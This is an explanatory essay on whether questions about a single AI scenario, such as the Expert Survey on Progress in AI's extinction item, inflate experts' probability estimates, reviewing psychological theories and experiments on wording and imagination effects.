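# Does asking about a single scenario inflate expert estimates of AI's impacts?

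## What scenario-focused questions are and what would count as inflation

Surveys of experts are one of the main sources of evidence about where artificial intelligence is heading and how it will affect society. Organisers ask experts for judgments, such as a probability or a date, by a set procedure called elicitation, and then publish the typical answers. Many of the best-known figures about AI come from scenario-focused questions, which describe one possible future and ask how likely it is or what would follow from it. Research on judgment gives some reason to suspect that such questions raise estimates, because a person who concentrates on one outcome can lose sight of whatever might prevent it. It is less clear whether this happens to experts on AI.

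### An example: the extinction question

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a survey of authors at leading AI venues that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) is the questionnaire as respondents saw it. Near the end, it has a one-sentence question about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, with a box below for a percentage.

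The question gives the respondent a cause and two outcomes joined by "or". Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that nobody can tell how much of each answer refers to literal extinction, and that the two outcomes may bring different causes to mind. The question has no date, so a catastrophe in 2040 and one in the year 3000 count equally. (In 2023 a random subset of respondents got a version limited to the next hundred years.) It doesn't list other futures that would share the same 100 percentage points, or mention anything that could stop the catastrophe, such as regulation, slow adoption or technical failure. Countervailing factors are forces like these that would prevent, delay or dampen the described outcome. An optional box invites respondents to name the considerations that mattered to them, but it comes after the box for the number.

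Respondents may still have considered the missing items, since AI researchers know that governments pass laws and that projects fail. The worry is focalism, which means thinking mostly about the event in the question and too little about other events that will affect the outcome. Someone who knows that regulation exists may not think of it in the half-minute it takes to type a number.

AI Impacts used a different format in another block of the same questionnaire, asking respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with extinction as the example of the worst. Anyone who gives the worst outcome 20% has only 80% left for the other four.

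### Conditional forecasts

That five-way question begins with an assumption, namely that "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist at some point. AI Impacts defines HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An answer on those terms is a conditional forecast, an estimate made on the assumption that some scenario comes true. An unconditional forecast makes no such assumption. If H stands for the arrival of HLMI and E for extinction, the two fit together like this:

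P(E) = P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)

A respondent might think that HLMI has a 50% chance of ever existing, that it would bring a 10% risk of extinction if it did, and that weaker AI brings none. Their unconditional estimate would be 5%. A reader who treats the 10% as unconditional doubles that estimate, even though the respondent made no mistake. The ESPAI extinction item mentions no assumption about HLMI, so respondents have to do this multiplication themselves, and some may skip it.

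Some surveys ask for conditional forecasts on purpose. In *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), the evaluation group METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what would happen to society given several hypothetical advances in AI. Superforecasters are people selected for their excellent records in past forecasting tournaments, usually without special knowledge of the subject. There is a good case for such questions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues argue that decision-makers can learn little from a bare probability about whether their own choices would change it, and recommend asking how forecasts shift under different policies.

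Conditions stated in a questionnaire are easily lost in summaries, however. AI Impacts asked when HLMI would exist on the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", and told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption". The instruction excludes slow adoption, and the assumption excludes wars and collapses. AI Impacts gave the feasibility instruction for the automation of occupations too, yet Sarma and colleagues describe the resulting estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents may have answered exactly what AI Impacts asked, while readers take the dates as forecasts of what will happen to jobs. Those readers would get an inflated impression of AI's impact, but it would come from misreading the answers rather than from where respondents focused their attention.

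### Higher probability and larger impact

A scenario-focused question could inflate an expert's estimate of how likely the scenario is, or of how large its effects would be if it happened. Suppose an economist gives a 20% chance to a scenario that would add 10 percentage points to annual growth. The expected gain is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Doubling either the probability or the size of the effect raises it to 4, so the expected gain alone isn't enough to tell which estimate changed.

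Psychologists first studied focalism as an error about the size of an effect, in research on how people predict their own feelings. Someone imagining the week after their football team's painful defeat pictures the defeat and forgets that work, friends and meals will dilute the disappointment. The prediction assumes that the defeat happens, so the error isn't about how likely it is. These studies therefore bear most directly on conditional forecasts of AI's effects. Applying them to the probability of extinction or full automation needs separate evidence.

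The same kind of neglect could plausibly inflate estimates of both likelihood and severity. A person judging how likely mass unemployment is may overlook things that would prevent it, and a person judging how bad it would be may overlook things that would soften it. But someone who concentrates on job losses might also forget knock-on effects that would make matters worse, such as those on tax revenue or politics, and a narrow question would then produce too low an estimate.

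Some survey items combine the probability of an impact with its size. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report how much concern 1,345 respondents thought each of eleven AI scenarios deserved. They note that a high rating could mean a scenario seemed especially disastrous, especially likely, or both, and that their data can't separate these. If an experiment raised such ratings, we therefore couldn't tell whether it had inflated respondents' estimates of probability, size, or both.

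### Coherence tests

"Inflation" can mean that an estimate is higher than the same people would give if they considered the future more broadly, or that it is higher than the truth. An estimate can be inflated in one sense but not the other. For example, a question that directs attention to a neglected danger may raise an estimate that was too low.

A coherence test can help show whether one way of asking inflates estimates relative to another. It checks whether answers to logically related questions are consistent, which doesn't require knowing what happened. The chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't should add up to 100%. A catastrophe within a hundred years can't be more likely than the same catastrophe at any time. The probabilities of the separate ways something could happen should add up to the probability that it happens at all, but support theory, a psychological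 account of how descriptions affect the probabilities people give, predicts that they often won't.

The most useful version here compares two wordings of one question. Suppose a polling firm asks 1,000 economists how likely it is that AI will do most of the bookkeeping in their country by 2035, and randomly assigns each of them a wording. Half get the bare question and answer 40% on average. The other half are also reminded that tax law, clients' habits and software errors could all delay the change, and they answer 25% on average. Both wordings ask about the same event, and random assignment makes groups this large nearly identical in what they know and believe, so at least one of the wordings must produce a wrong answer.

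But the experiment doesn't show which one. If the best estimate is 25%, the bare question inflated the answers. If it is 40%, the answers to the bare question were accurate and the reminder made people too cautious. If it is 10%, both groups were too high and the reminder corrected only part of the error. If it is 60%, both were too low and the reminder increased the error. A reminder that mentions only obstacles is one-sided too, so its answers aren't necessarily better just because it prompts more thought.

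The argument also depends on the two wordings meaning the same thing and giving the same information. If the economists learned something new from the reminder, both groups may have answered sensibly given what they knew. Real surveys often don't meet this condition. In ESPAI, respondents put the automation of all occupations about seventy years later than HLMI, though the two sound almost equivalent. Grace and colleagues call this a framing effect to the extent that the questions refer to the same event. But they note that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted, and that the question about all occupations followed a series of questions about particular jobs.

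Comparisons between separate surveys are even weaker evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at Harvard whose organisers adapted the ESPAI extinction item. Before the event, the audience gave a mean of 50.5%, against 16.2% among the AI researchers in ESPAI. But the audience had chosen to attend, picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered after more than two years of further AI progress. The organisers had also added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", which asked people to set countervailing factors aside. With so many differences, nobody can say how much of the gap the added word explains.

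### Accuracy tests

An accuracy test compares forecasts with what happened, so we can't know which wording was closer to the truth until the outcomes are in. A single outcome is weak evidence, because an event with a 25% chance and one with a 40% chance can each happen or not. The usual scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. If the bookkeepers keep their jobs, the 40% forecast scores 0.16 and the 25% forecast 0.06. If AI takes over their work, the scores are 0.36 and 0.56. Separating good judgment from luck therefore takes many similar questions. If 38 out of 100 such events happened, the bare wording would have been about right. If only 12 did, both wordings would have inflated the answers.

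The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was partly an attempt to make such tests possible for catastrophic risks. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. By the time of the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, all of them short-range questions on topics such as AI benchmarks and the cost of green hydrogen. The Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risk, so a good record on them doesn't yet show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

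In summer 2025 the Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a more frequent exercise in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer monthly surveys (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). These surveys produce short-range forecasts that can be scored quickly, but the best-known LEAP result concerns three broad scenarios for 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) disputes the Institute's summary of that result.

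Forecasts about the scenarios that attract most attention may never be tested for accuracy. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be compatible with an extinction forecast of 5% and with one of 0.01%, and if extinction happened, nobody would be around to score the forecasts. Similarly, the forecasts METR's respondents gave about the effects of a hypothetical advance can be tested only if the advance takes place. Even if a test showed that experts' forecasts were too high, it wouldn't show whether the cause was the narrow question, professional enthusiasm or a mistaken theory of AI progress. Separating these causes requires a study that randomly assigns question wordings and has known outcomes.

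### Medians and means

Either test needs a single figure for each group, and the choice of figure can change the result. Suppose nine experts give a scenario 1% and a tenth gives it 60%. The median, the middle answer when they are in order, is 1%, and the mean is (9 × 1 + 60) / 10 = 6.9%. If the question's focus had affected only the tenth expert, who would otherwise have said 30%, it would have raised the mean from 3.9% to 6.9% and left the median at 1%. If the focus had instead raised the other nine from 1% to 2% while the tenth stayed at 60%, the median would have doubled and the mean would have risen only from 6.9% to 7.8%.

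Answers about extreme AI outcomes are skewed in this way. For the 2023 extinction question, the preprint of the ESPAI paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among 1,321 respondents. For the worst outcome in the five-outcome question, the median was also 5%, but the mean was 9%. The question format made no difference to the median, but it may have made a large difference to the mean.

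Medians can also mislead in a coherence test that adds up parts, because the medians for the parts needn't sum to the median for the whole. Suppose three experts judge two dangers, A and B, that can't both happen. The first gives them 10% and 0%, the second 10% and 10%, and the third 0% and 10%. If each adds correctly, their estimates for "A or B" are 10%, 20% and 10%. The median is 10% for A, 10% for B and 10% for "A or B". The medians for A and B therefore sum to 20%, twice the median for "A or B", even though every expert was coherent. Means don't have this problem. Here they are 6.7%, 6.7% and 13.3%, which add up apart from rounding.

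It is safer to compare a broad event with a narrower one that it includes, because if no respondent rates the narrower event as more likely, neither its median nor its mean can be higher. In 2023, the median was 5% for the general extinction question and 10% for a version limited to humans losing control of AI. Different people answered the two versions, so chance may account for part of the gap. The doubling also makes the difference in answers look larger than it was. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% was 47% for the general version and 51% for the narrower one, and the median jumps to at least 10% when that share passes half.

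## Theories of why attention to one outcome changes its estimate

Psychologists have several explanations for why the wording of a question changes the probabilities people give. Some imply that asking about a single AI scenario inflates estimates, and others imply that it can lower them. Two more leave open whether respondents are overlooking anything.

### Support theory

In ordinary probability theory, a probability belongs to an event, however anyone describes it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions instead. A person comparing description A with description B considers the evidence that comes to mind for each. Tversky and Koehler call the strength of this evidence support, or s, and the person's judgment is

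P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A question about a single AI scenario describes that scenario and groups all the alternatives as "anything else". Suppose an economist is judging whether AI will do most office work by 2035. If the scenario has a support of 2 in the economist's mind, and the bare thought that it won't happen has a support of 6, the estimate is 2 / (2 + 6) = 25%. Another questionnaire splits "it won't happen" into three outcomes: regulators forbid it, firms adopt the technology too slowly, or the technology isn't good enough. Each outcome brings its own reasons to mind. If each has a support of 4, the alternatives have 12 in total and the estimate falls to 2 / (2 + 12) = 14%, although the economist has learned nothing new about AI.

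"It won't happen" is a packed description, which names the event as a whole, and the list of three is an unpacked description of the same event. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, give two reasons why unpacking might add support. The list may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, and naming a possibility makes it more prominent even to people who remembered it. AI researchers presumably need little reminding that regulation exists, so for them most of the effect would have to come from prominence.

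Under support theory, naming the separate outcomes that make up a scenario should raise the probability people give it. Yuval Rottenstreich and Amos Tversky tested this in 1997 with a criminal trial. People gave a higher median probability to "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than others gave to the trial not ending in a guilty verdict, although the two descriptions are equivalent. The ESPAI extinction question also names two outcomes, so it should get higher answers than a question that uses a single term for both.

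The best-known consequence is subadditivity, where the probabilities people give to the parts of an event add up to more than the probability they give to the whole. In one experiment, people estimated an 18% chance that a death in the United States was due to cancer, 22% to a heart attack and 33% to some other natural cause, a total of 73%. Others estimated a 58% chance that it was due to any natural cause. People judging cancer or heart attacks compare that one cause with all the others lumped together as "everything else", so each cause gets too high a probability.

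But under the formula, the probabilities of A and B always add up to 100%. The economist who says 25% for the office scenario will say 75% for its failure, and Tversky and Koehler found that judgments of two complementary events add up to 100%. An expert can therefore pass the simplest coherence test while neglecting every obstacle to the scenario. Only a comparison with an unpacked wording, which lists the obstacles separately, would reveal the neglect.

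Support theory, however, doesn't specify how far to unpack. If the questionnaire had listed ten ways for the office scenario to fail, each with a support of 4, the answer would have been 2/42, or about 5%. The theory gives no reason to consider 5% more accurate than 14% or 25%. The effect of unpacking is also less dependable than the formula suggests. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) point out in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted a rise from unpacking in three problems and observed it in two.

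### Partition dependence

Someone who knows nothing about ten job candidates might give each a 10% chance of being hired. Psychologists call this equal split an ignorance prior. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005) that people start from equal shares even when they know something, and then adjust too little. This produces partition dependence, in which the probability people give an outcome changes with the number and choice of answer categories.

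Clemen and Canan Ulu put the idea into a formula in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008), as a weighted mixture of the support for an event and an equal share for every category. In a simple version with n categories and a weight w on the equal share,

reported probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × 1/n

If a respondent believes that an AI catastrophe has a 3% chance, and w is 0.2, they report 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 50% = 12.4% when given two answer boxes, "happens" and "doesn't happen". With five boxes they report 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 20% = 6.4%. A question with a single box for a percentage works like the two-box version, because the respondent is implicitly dividing 100% between yes and no. Offering a full set of n outcomes is a possible remedy, but it replaces the pull towards 50% with a pull towards 1/n.

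On this theory, questions about one scenario exaggerate only the outcomes that the respondent thinks unlikely. With two boxes and the example's weight of 0.2, someone who believes that rapid AI progress has an 80% chance would report only 74%. A respondent's answer also limits how large w can be. Someone who believes a catastrophe is impossible would still report half of w, so anyone who answers 5% has a weight of at most 0.1. At least half of the respondents to the 2023 ESPAI extinction question gave 5% or less, so a weight of 0.2 is too high for them, though it might describe some of those who gave larger answers.

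A question's wording alone can suggest how many categories to consider. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, while asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated an experiment that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003, asking 603 Americans both versions. The median was 24% for the two-way wording and 15% for the seven-way wording. For a job applicant's chance of an offer, the two-way wording gave 70% and a ten-way wording 50%. In another weather question, where the seven-way wording implied five chances in seven, it raised the median from 60% to 71%.

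Most of these effects were smaller than in 2003, though, and in two tests the wording made no reliable difference: estimates about a share price, and a choice between a sure payment and a gamble. Only 19% of those who saw the two-way question about Sunday answered within five points of 50%, so most people did more than divide the total equally.

Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject, but that leading experts in decision analysis still show it. AI researchers know a great deal about AI systems, which may reduce the bias when they forecast a benchmark score. It is less clear that this counts as knowing how often a new technology destroys a civilisation. Fox and Levav argue that people judging conditional probabilities also combine an evaluation of the evidence with a naive count of the possible events. If so, the bias should affect conditional forecasts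 too.

Support theory and partition dependence both predict that splitting up the alternative lowers the estimate for the scenario. A survey could test between them by splitting the alternative without suggesting new obstacles, for example by replacing "full automation won't happen by 2060" with "it will happen between 2060 and 2080", "it will happen after 2080" and "it will never happen". The extra dates bring to mind few new reasons why automation might not happen by 2060, so support theory predicts only a small fall in the estimate, while partition dependence predicts about as large a fall as splitting the alternative into three substantive obstacles would cause.

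### Detailed stories and the conjunction fallacy

Unlike the previous two theories, Kahneman and Tversky's simulation heuristic depends on whether the scenario makes a good story, because people who use it judge an outcome's probability by how easily they can imagine a sequence of events that leads there. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1974) had already given the example of an adventurous expedition. Someone who pictures many vivid difficulties will think the expedition very dangerous, even if those difficulties are unlikely, while someone who fails to think of a real danger will underestimate the risk. Focusing on a scenario could therefore raise its estimate if respondents can easily picture how it would come about, and do much less if they can't.

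Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less probable. Suppose an AI scenario has five steps: a company automates its own research, its systems improve rapidly, rivals copy them, governments fail to respond, and most office workers lose their jobs. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has a chance of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Because each step sounds likely and seems to explain the next, a reader may well estimate 50%.

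People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman had participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. In some versions of the experiment, more than 80% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". The fallacy also appears in political forecasts. *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, recounts a 1981 experiment in which 68% of subjects thought Ronald Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers.

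Subjects in these experiments saw both statements and still chose the longer one. Respondents to an AI survey usually see only one description, so they cannot notice a contradiction. Tversky and Kahneman first showed the two statements about Linda to different groups, and did the same in their 1983 forecasting experiment on Poland. The two ESPAI extinction questions have the same form. The narrower one adds a cause, and it got the higher median.

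The same habits can lead people to underestimate a catastrophe. Tversky and Kahneman noted in 1974 that people overestimate the chance that every step in a chain succeeds but underestimate the chance that at least one of many things goes wrong. If ten independent routes to an AI catastrophe each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A respondent who judged the danger by the most vivid route would give far too low an estimate. Whether a detailed question inflates the estimate therefore depends partly on whether respondents think it asks about one specific scenario or a whole class of outcomes.

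It is unclear how much of this applies to the probabilities in AI surveys. The review *Analyizing the Conjunction Fallacy as a Fact* (2024) found 272 articles with experiments on probability estimates, but only 37 reported their data well, and those contain almost nothing on events with a probability below 10%. Psychologists also don't agree on what causes the fallacy, as *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* notes. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that Linda resembles the stereotype of a feminist bank teller more than that of a bank teller. But people also commit the fallacy when betting on unique future events, which have no stereotype to match. AI scenarios are unique future events too, so the fallacy could affect estimates of them even if that explanation is wrong.

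### Why naming more can lower an estimate

Steven Sloman, Rottenstreich, Fox and colleagues found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (2004) that naming typical examples of a category had no effect on its estimated probability, and that naming untypical ones lowered it. For example, people gave a lower probability to death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" than to death from "a disease". The finding challenges support theory's prediction that unpacking a description into examples never lowers its probability.

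Sloman and colleagues suggest that people interpret a category narrowly. The words "a disease" make them think of the most common fatal diseases. When the question names less common ones, they consider those instead of the examples they would have thought of themselves. The total falls if the named diseases have weak support and rises if they have strong support.

Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski tested a related idea in 2001 with 162 students. One of their descriptions was of a happy eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Others were given a typical example ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") or an untypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Across all the descriptions, the average estimate was 56.2 with no example, 57.3 with a typical one and 44.6 with an untypical one. Another group memorised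 a list that included the untypical example before answering the plain question, and their average was 55.0. Having the example in mind had no effect by itself, so it seems to matter only when it is part of the question.

This predicts the opposite effect for some AI questions. A survey that asked about human extinction "through a runaway weather-control system or any other AI-related cause" might get lower answers than one that asked about extinction from AI. Reminding respondents of obstacles to a scenario could also raise their estimate instead of lowering it. If the named obstacles are far-fetched, respondents may consider them in place of ordinary ones such as cost and regulation.

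Across four experiments with 1,115 participants, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai found that people gave higher probabilities when the listed examples were diverse than when they were similar. For instance, people gave a higher probability to a trip to "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city" than to one with Warsaw, Budapest and Prague as the examples. *Unpacking estimates of task duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014) found that breaking a task into components can lengthen, shorten or leave unchanged the time people expect it to take, depending on how typical the components are and when they occur. Naming the steps towards full automation could therefore make experts' dates earlier or later.

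Detail can also lower an estimate by making the description harder to process. Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, found in six studies that unpacking an event into its details often made it seem less likely, especially when people could already easily recall those details. The longer description seemed less simple, and people took this as a sign that the event was improbable. This effect should be strongest for AI specialists, who already know most of what a detailed AI scenario would mention. In *Making probability judgments of future product failures* (2012), Biswas, Keller and Burman found that as consumers imagined more reasons why a product might fail, the probability they gave to failure rose at first and then fell.

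An estimate can even be too low when a question names no examples. In *A note on superadditive probability judgment* (1999), Macchi, Osherson and Krantz asked some people for the probability that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and others for the probability that petrol freezes at a lower temperature than alcohol. The average answers added up to less than 100%. People who know of no reason to believe a statement seem to give it a low probability, forgetting that they know just as little in favour of the alternative. An expert with no clear idea of how AI would transform an industry might give that scenario a low probability for the same reason, and might have done the same if asked about the opposite scenario.

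### Random error

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, derive subadditivity and the conjunction fallacy without assuming that people use any of these heuristics. In their model, people estimate a probability by recalling past episodes and counting those in which the event happened. They misread each episode with a small probability d, taking a "no" for a "yes" or the reverse. For a rare event there are far more "no" episodes to misread, so the errors add more false cases than they remove. If P is the estimate that someone with a perfect memory would give, the average estimate is

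P + d − 2dP

With d at 0.1, a 3% probability becomes 3% + 10% − 0.6% = 12.4%. Partition dependence predicted the same figure for the two-box question, because the two formulas are identical when w = 2d and n = 2. No amount of data from a single yes-or-no question could show whether respondents are drawn towards equal shares or make random errors. Random error also lowers high probabilities, so a 90% chance becomes 82%.

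In this model, subadditivity arises because the estimate for each part of an event has its own error. The estimates for n separate parts add up to more than the estimate for the whole, by (n − 1)d on average. In the experiment on causes of death, the estimates for the three parts exceeded the estimate for the whole by 15 points, which requires a d of only 0.075. For an event and its opposite, the errors cancel and the estimates add up to 100%. A coherence test that adds up parts could therefore show a large discrepancy even if the experts had overlooked nothing.

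Costello and Watts tested their account by asking people for the probabilities of A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". In probability theory, adding the probabilities of A and B and subtracting the other two gives zero. Their model predicts that people's estimates should also give zero on average, because the errors in the first two offset those in the other two. In two experiments the averages were very close to zero, even though the individual estimates were biased. If people had used a different shortcut for each kind of question, the biases could have cancelled only by coincidence.

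However, the model doesn't explain some results of experiments that compare wordings, such as why people judge a trip to Europe more likely when the example cities are more diverse, or why their answers about Sunday's temperature change when the question mentions the hottest day. It also relies on remembered episodes, which people don't have for human extinction.

In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) propose that people can estimate a probability without memories of similar events. People imagine a small number of cases, N, and count those in which the event happens, S. They then adjust for the small sample by adding β cases in which the event happens and β in which it doesn't, so their estimate is (S + β) / (N + 2β). If β is 1 and an expert imagines ten futures, none of which includes extinction, the expert's estimate is 1/12, or about 8%. With a hundred such futures,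 it would be 1/102, or about 1%.

For simple events, this model gives the same average estimates as Costello and Watts's, but Zhu and colleagues regard the adjustment as rational. Someone who has imagined only ten futures has no reason to rule out an eleventh kind, and a hedged estimate is more accurate on average. An expert's answer of 8% to an extinction question may therefore reflect how many futures they imagined more than what they believe about AI. The model also allows for effects of attention, since a named example can influence which cases people imagine first. Zhu and colleagues use this to explain why unpacking sometimes raises estimates and sometimes lowers them.

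### Wording as information

Respondents may also treat the wording of a question as evidence about what the organisers mean or believe. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners assume a speaker has a reason for saying what they say. A respondent who reads "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" may reasonably conclude that the question is about Eastern Europe, and give a lower probability because they are judging a narrower event. Someone who reads about AI catastrophes "such as cyberattacks and engineered viruses" may leave accidents out of their estimate.

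Experimenters have tried to prevent such misreadings. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski stated the alternative in every question, asking about hating some types of pets "as opposed to loving all pets", but untypical examples still lowered the estimates. In studies of the conjunction fallacy, some people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Costello and Watts report that when researchers rule out this reading, for example by having people bet on the outcomes, the share who commit the fallacy falls from more than 80% to between 10% and 50%. Misreading thus explains only part of the effect. Fox and Clemen similarly concluded that neither ambiguous categories nor participants' guesses about what the experimenter wanted could fully account for partition dependence.

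Respondents' inferences about the organisers' beliefs are harder to rule out in a survey on AI. If a questionnaire on AI's long-run effects gives extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome, a respondent who had thought 0.1% was a sensible estimate may infer that informed people consider the danger serious. Raising the estimate to 1% would then be a reasonable response to new information. This effect should be weakest among people who already know the debate, so it better explains inflated answers from the public than from AI researchers. But partition dependence also weakens with knowledge, so a difference between novices and experts wouldn't by itself show which of the two caused the inflation.

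### What each theory predicts for an AI question

Several of these processes could operate in the same respondent, and some would offset each other. The most useful observations are those for which the theories make different predictions.

| Theory | Estimate for a single AI scenario | Observation that would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Support theory | Higher than if the question also listed obstacles | Naming obstacles lowers the estimate, while splitting the alternative by date hardly changes it |
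| Partition dependence | Closer to 50%, so higher for unlikely scenarios and lower for likely ones | Splitting the alternative by date lowers the estimate as much as naming obstacles does |
| Simulation heuristic | Higher when the scenario is a detailed and coherent story | Adding a plausible step raises the estimate, though the longer story is less probable |
| Untypical unpacking | Lower when the question names odd examples with weak support | Typical examples leave the estimate unchanged and odd ones lower it |
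| Detail as a sign of low likelihood | Lower when the description is long, especially among specialists | The same details in simpler form lower the estimate less |
| Random error | Closer to 50%, whatever the wording | Reminders of obstacles have no effect, and people whose answers vary more on repetition overestimate rare events more |
| Wording as information | Closer to what the organisers seem to believe | The effect disappears when respondents learn that a computer chose the wording at random |

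## Laboratory experiments on imagining, explaining and focusing

Psychologists have also tested the effect of attention more directly than by rewording a question. They asked people to imagine or explain one outcome, or to think about everything else that would be going on, before making a forecast. Some experiments measured how likely people thought an event was, and others measured how much difference they expected it to make.

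### Imagining an event and judging it likely

Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine the result, some with Jimmy Carter winning and others with Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning. Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the victory they had imagined. Their forecasts were no different from those of students who had only imagined it, so imagining the outcome seems to have been enough to shift forecasts.

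This is a coherence test, so it doesn't show which group's estimates moved, or by how much. Carter won, but a single election can't show whether imagining an outcome makes forecasts more or less accurate.

In Carroll's second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl, a prestigious postseason game, but the two groups predicted similar win-loss records. Invitations depend heavily on that record, so imagining a good season apparently made a memorable result seem more likely without changing the record students expected. If AI forecasts work the same way, imagining a scenario should bias estimates of whether it will happen more than estimates of a quantity, such as a benchmark score or a growth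 rate. However, one experiment with 93 students is weak evidence.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime, and in both cases people came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Wishful thinking can't explain both results, since few people want to be arrested. The same researchers had some homeowners imagine watching and enjoying cable television, while others received an information packet about it. Those who had imagined it were more likely to subscribe later. This finding is the most striking because it concerns what people did, but it is also the least relevant to forecasting. Subscribing is a choice, and imagining the benefits may have made people want cable television more without changing any estimate of probability.

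Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, review a series of similar experiments and call the effect robust. In an early one, from 1977, Ross, Lepper and colleagues gave participants the case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain in writing why a patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. Participants knew the event was hypothetical but still judged it more likely afterwards. Other researchers found the same effect with sporting events and with people's own success at solving anagrams. In one experiment, people who had explained a theory about social behaviour were still more confident in it a week later. The effect may be less dependable than it looks in the published record, because many of these experiments come from overlapping groups of researchers and all predate the practice of publishing an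 analysis plan before collecting data.

These tasks also differ from an ordinary survey. Hirt and Markman write that merely specifying an event makes people see it as more likely, but participants in the experiments they describe imagined the event or wrote an explanation of it. Someone who spends half a minute on the ESPAI extinction question may do neither. Asking panel members to write out how a scenario might come about before they give a probability is much closer to the laboratory task, and the experiments suggest that it would raise their estimates.

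### Events that are hard to imagine

Researchers in the 1980s usually explained these results by the availability heuristic, a close relative of the simulation heuristic. People using the availability heuristic judge an event's probability by how easily examples or images of it come to mind, so those who struggle to imagine an event should conclude that it is unlikely.

In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, reprinted from 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues had people imagine catching a disease. This raised the probability people gave to catching it when the symptoms were easy to picture, but lowered it when they were hard to picture.

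AI scenarios vary greatly in how easy they are to imagine. An AI cyberattack on a power grid is fairly easy to picture, while a gradual loss of human influence over institutions, in which no single event stands out, is much harder. Asking people to imagine each scenario could therefore inflate their estimate for the cyberattack and deflate their estimate for the loss of influence, even if the loss of influence is the greater danger. The effect could also differ between respondents to the same question. ESPAI's general extinction question leaves the route to extinction open, so the effect would raise the estimate of a researcher who has a vivid route in mind and lower the estimate of one who tries to think of a route and fails.

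The second researcher's reaction may be reasonable. A specialist who has searched hard for a mechanism that would produce some outcome and found none has some evidence against that outcome, though not proof that it is impossible. By contrast, the difficulty of picturing a disease's symptoms is almost no evidence about how many people catch it. When an AI scenario is hard to imagine, it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the scenario and how much from the person's imagination.

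### Temporarily assuming that something is true

Derek Koehler, who later developed support theory with Tversky, offered a different account in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He reviewed the experiments and concluded that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true because they temporarily assume it is. To explain how Carter might win, a student assumes for the moment that he does, then checks how well this fits the evidence. That assumption affects how the student sees the problem, what evidence they look for and how they interpret it. The evidence may fit a Ford victory just as well, but the student doesn't check.

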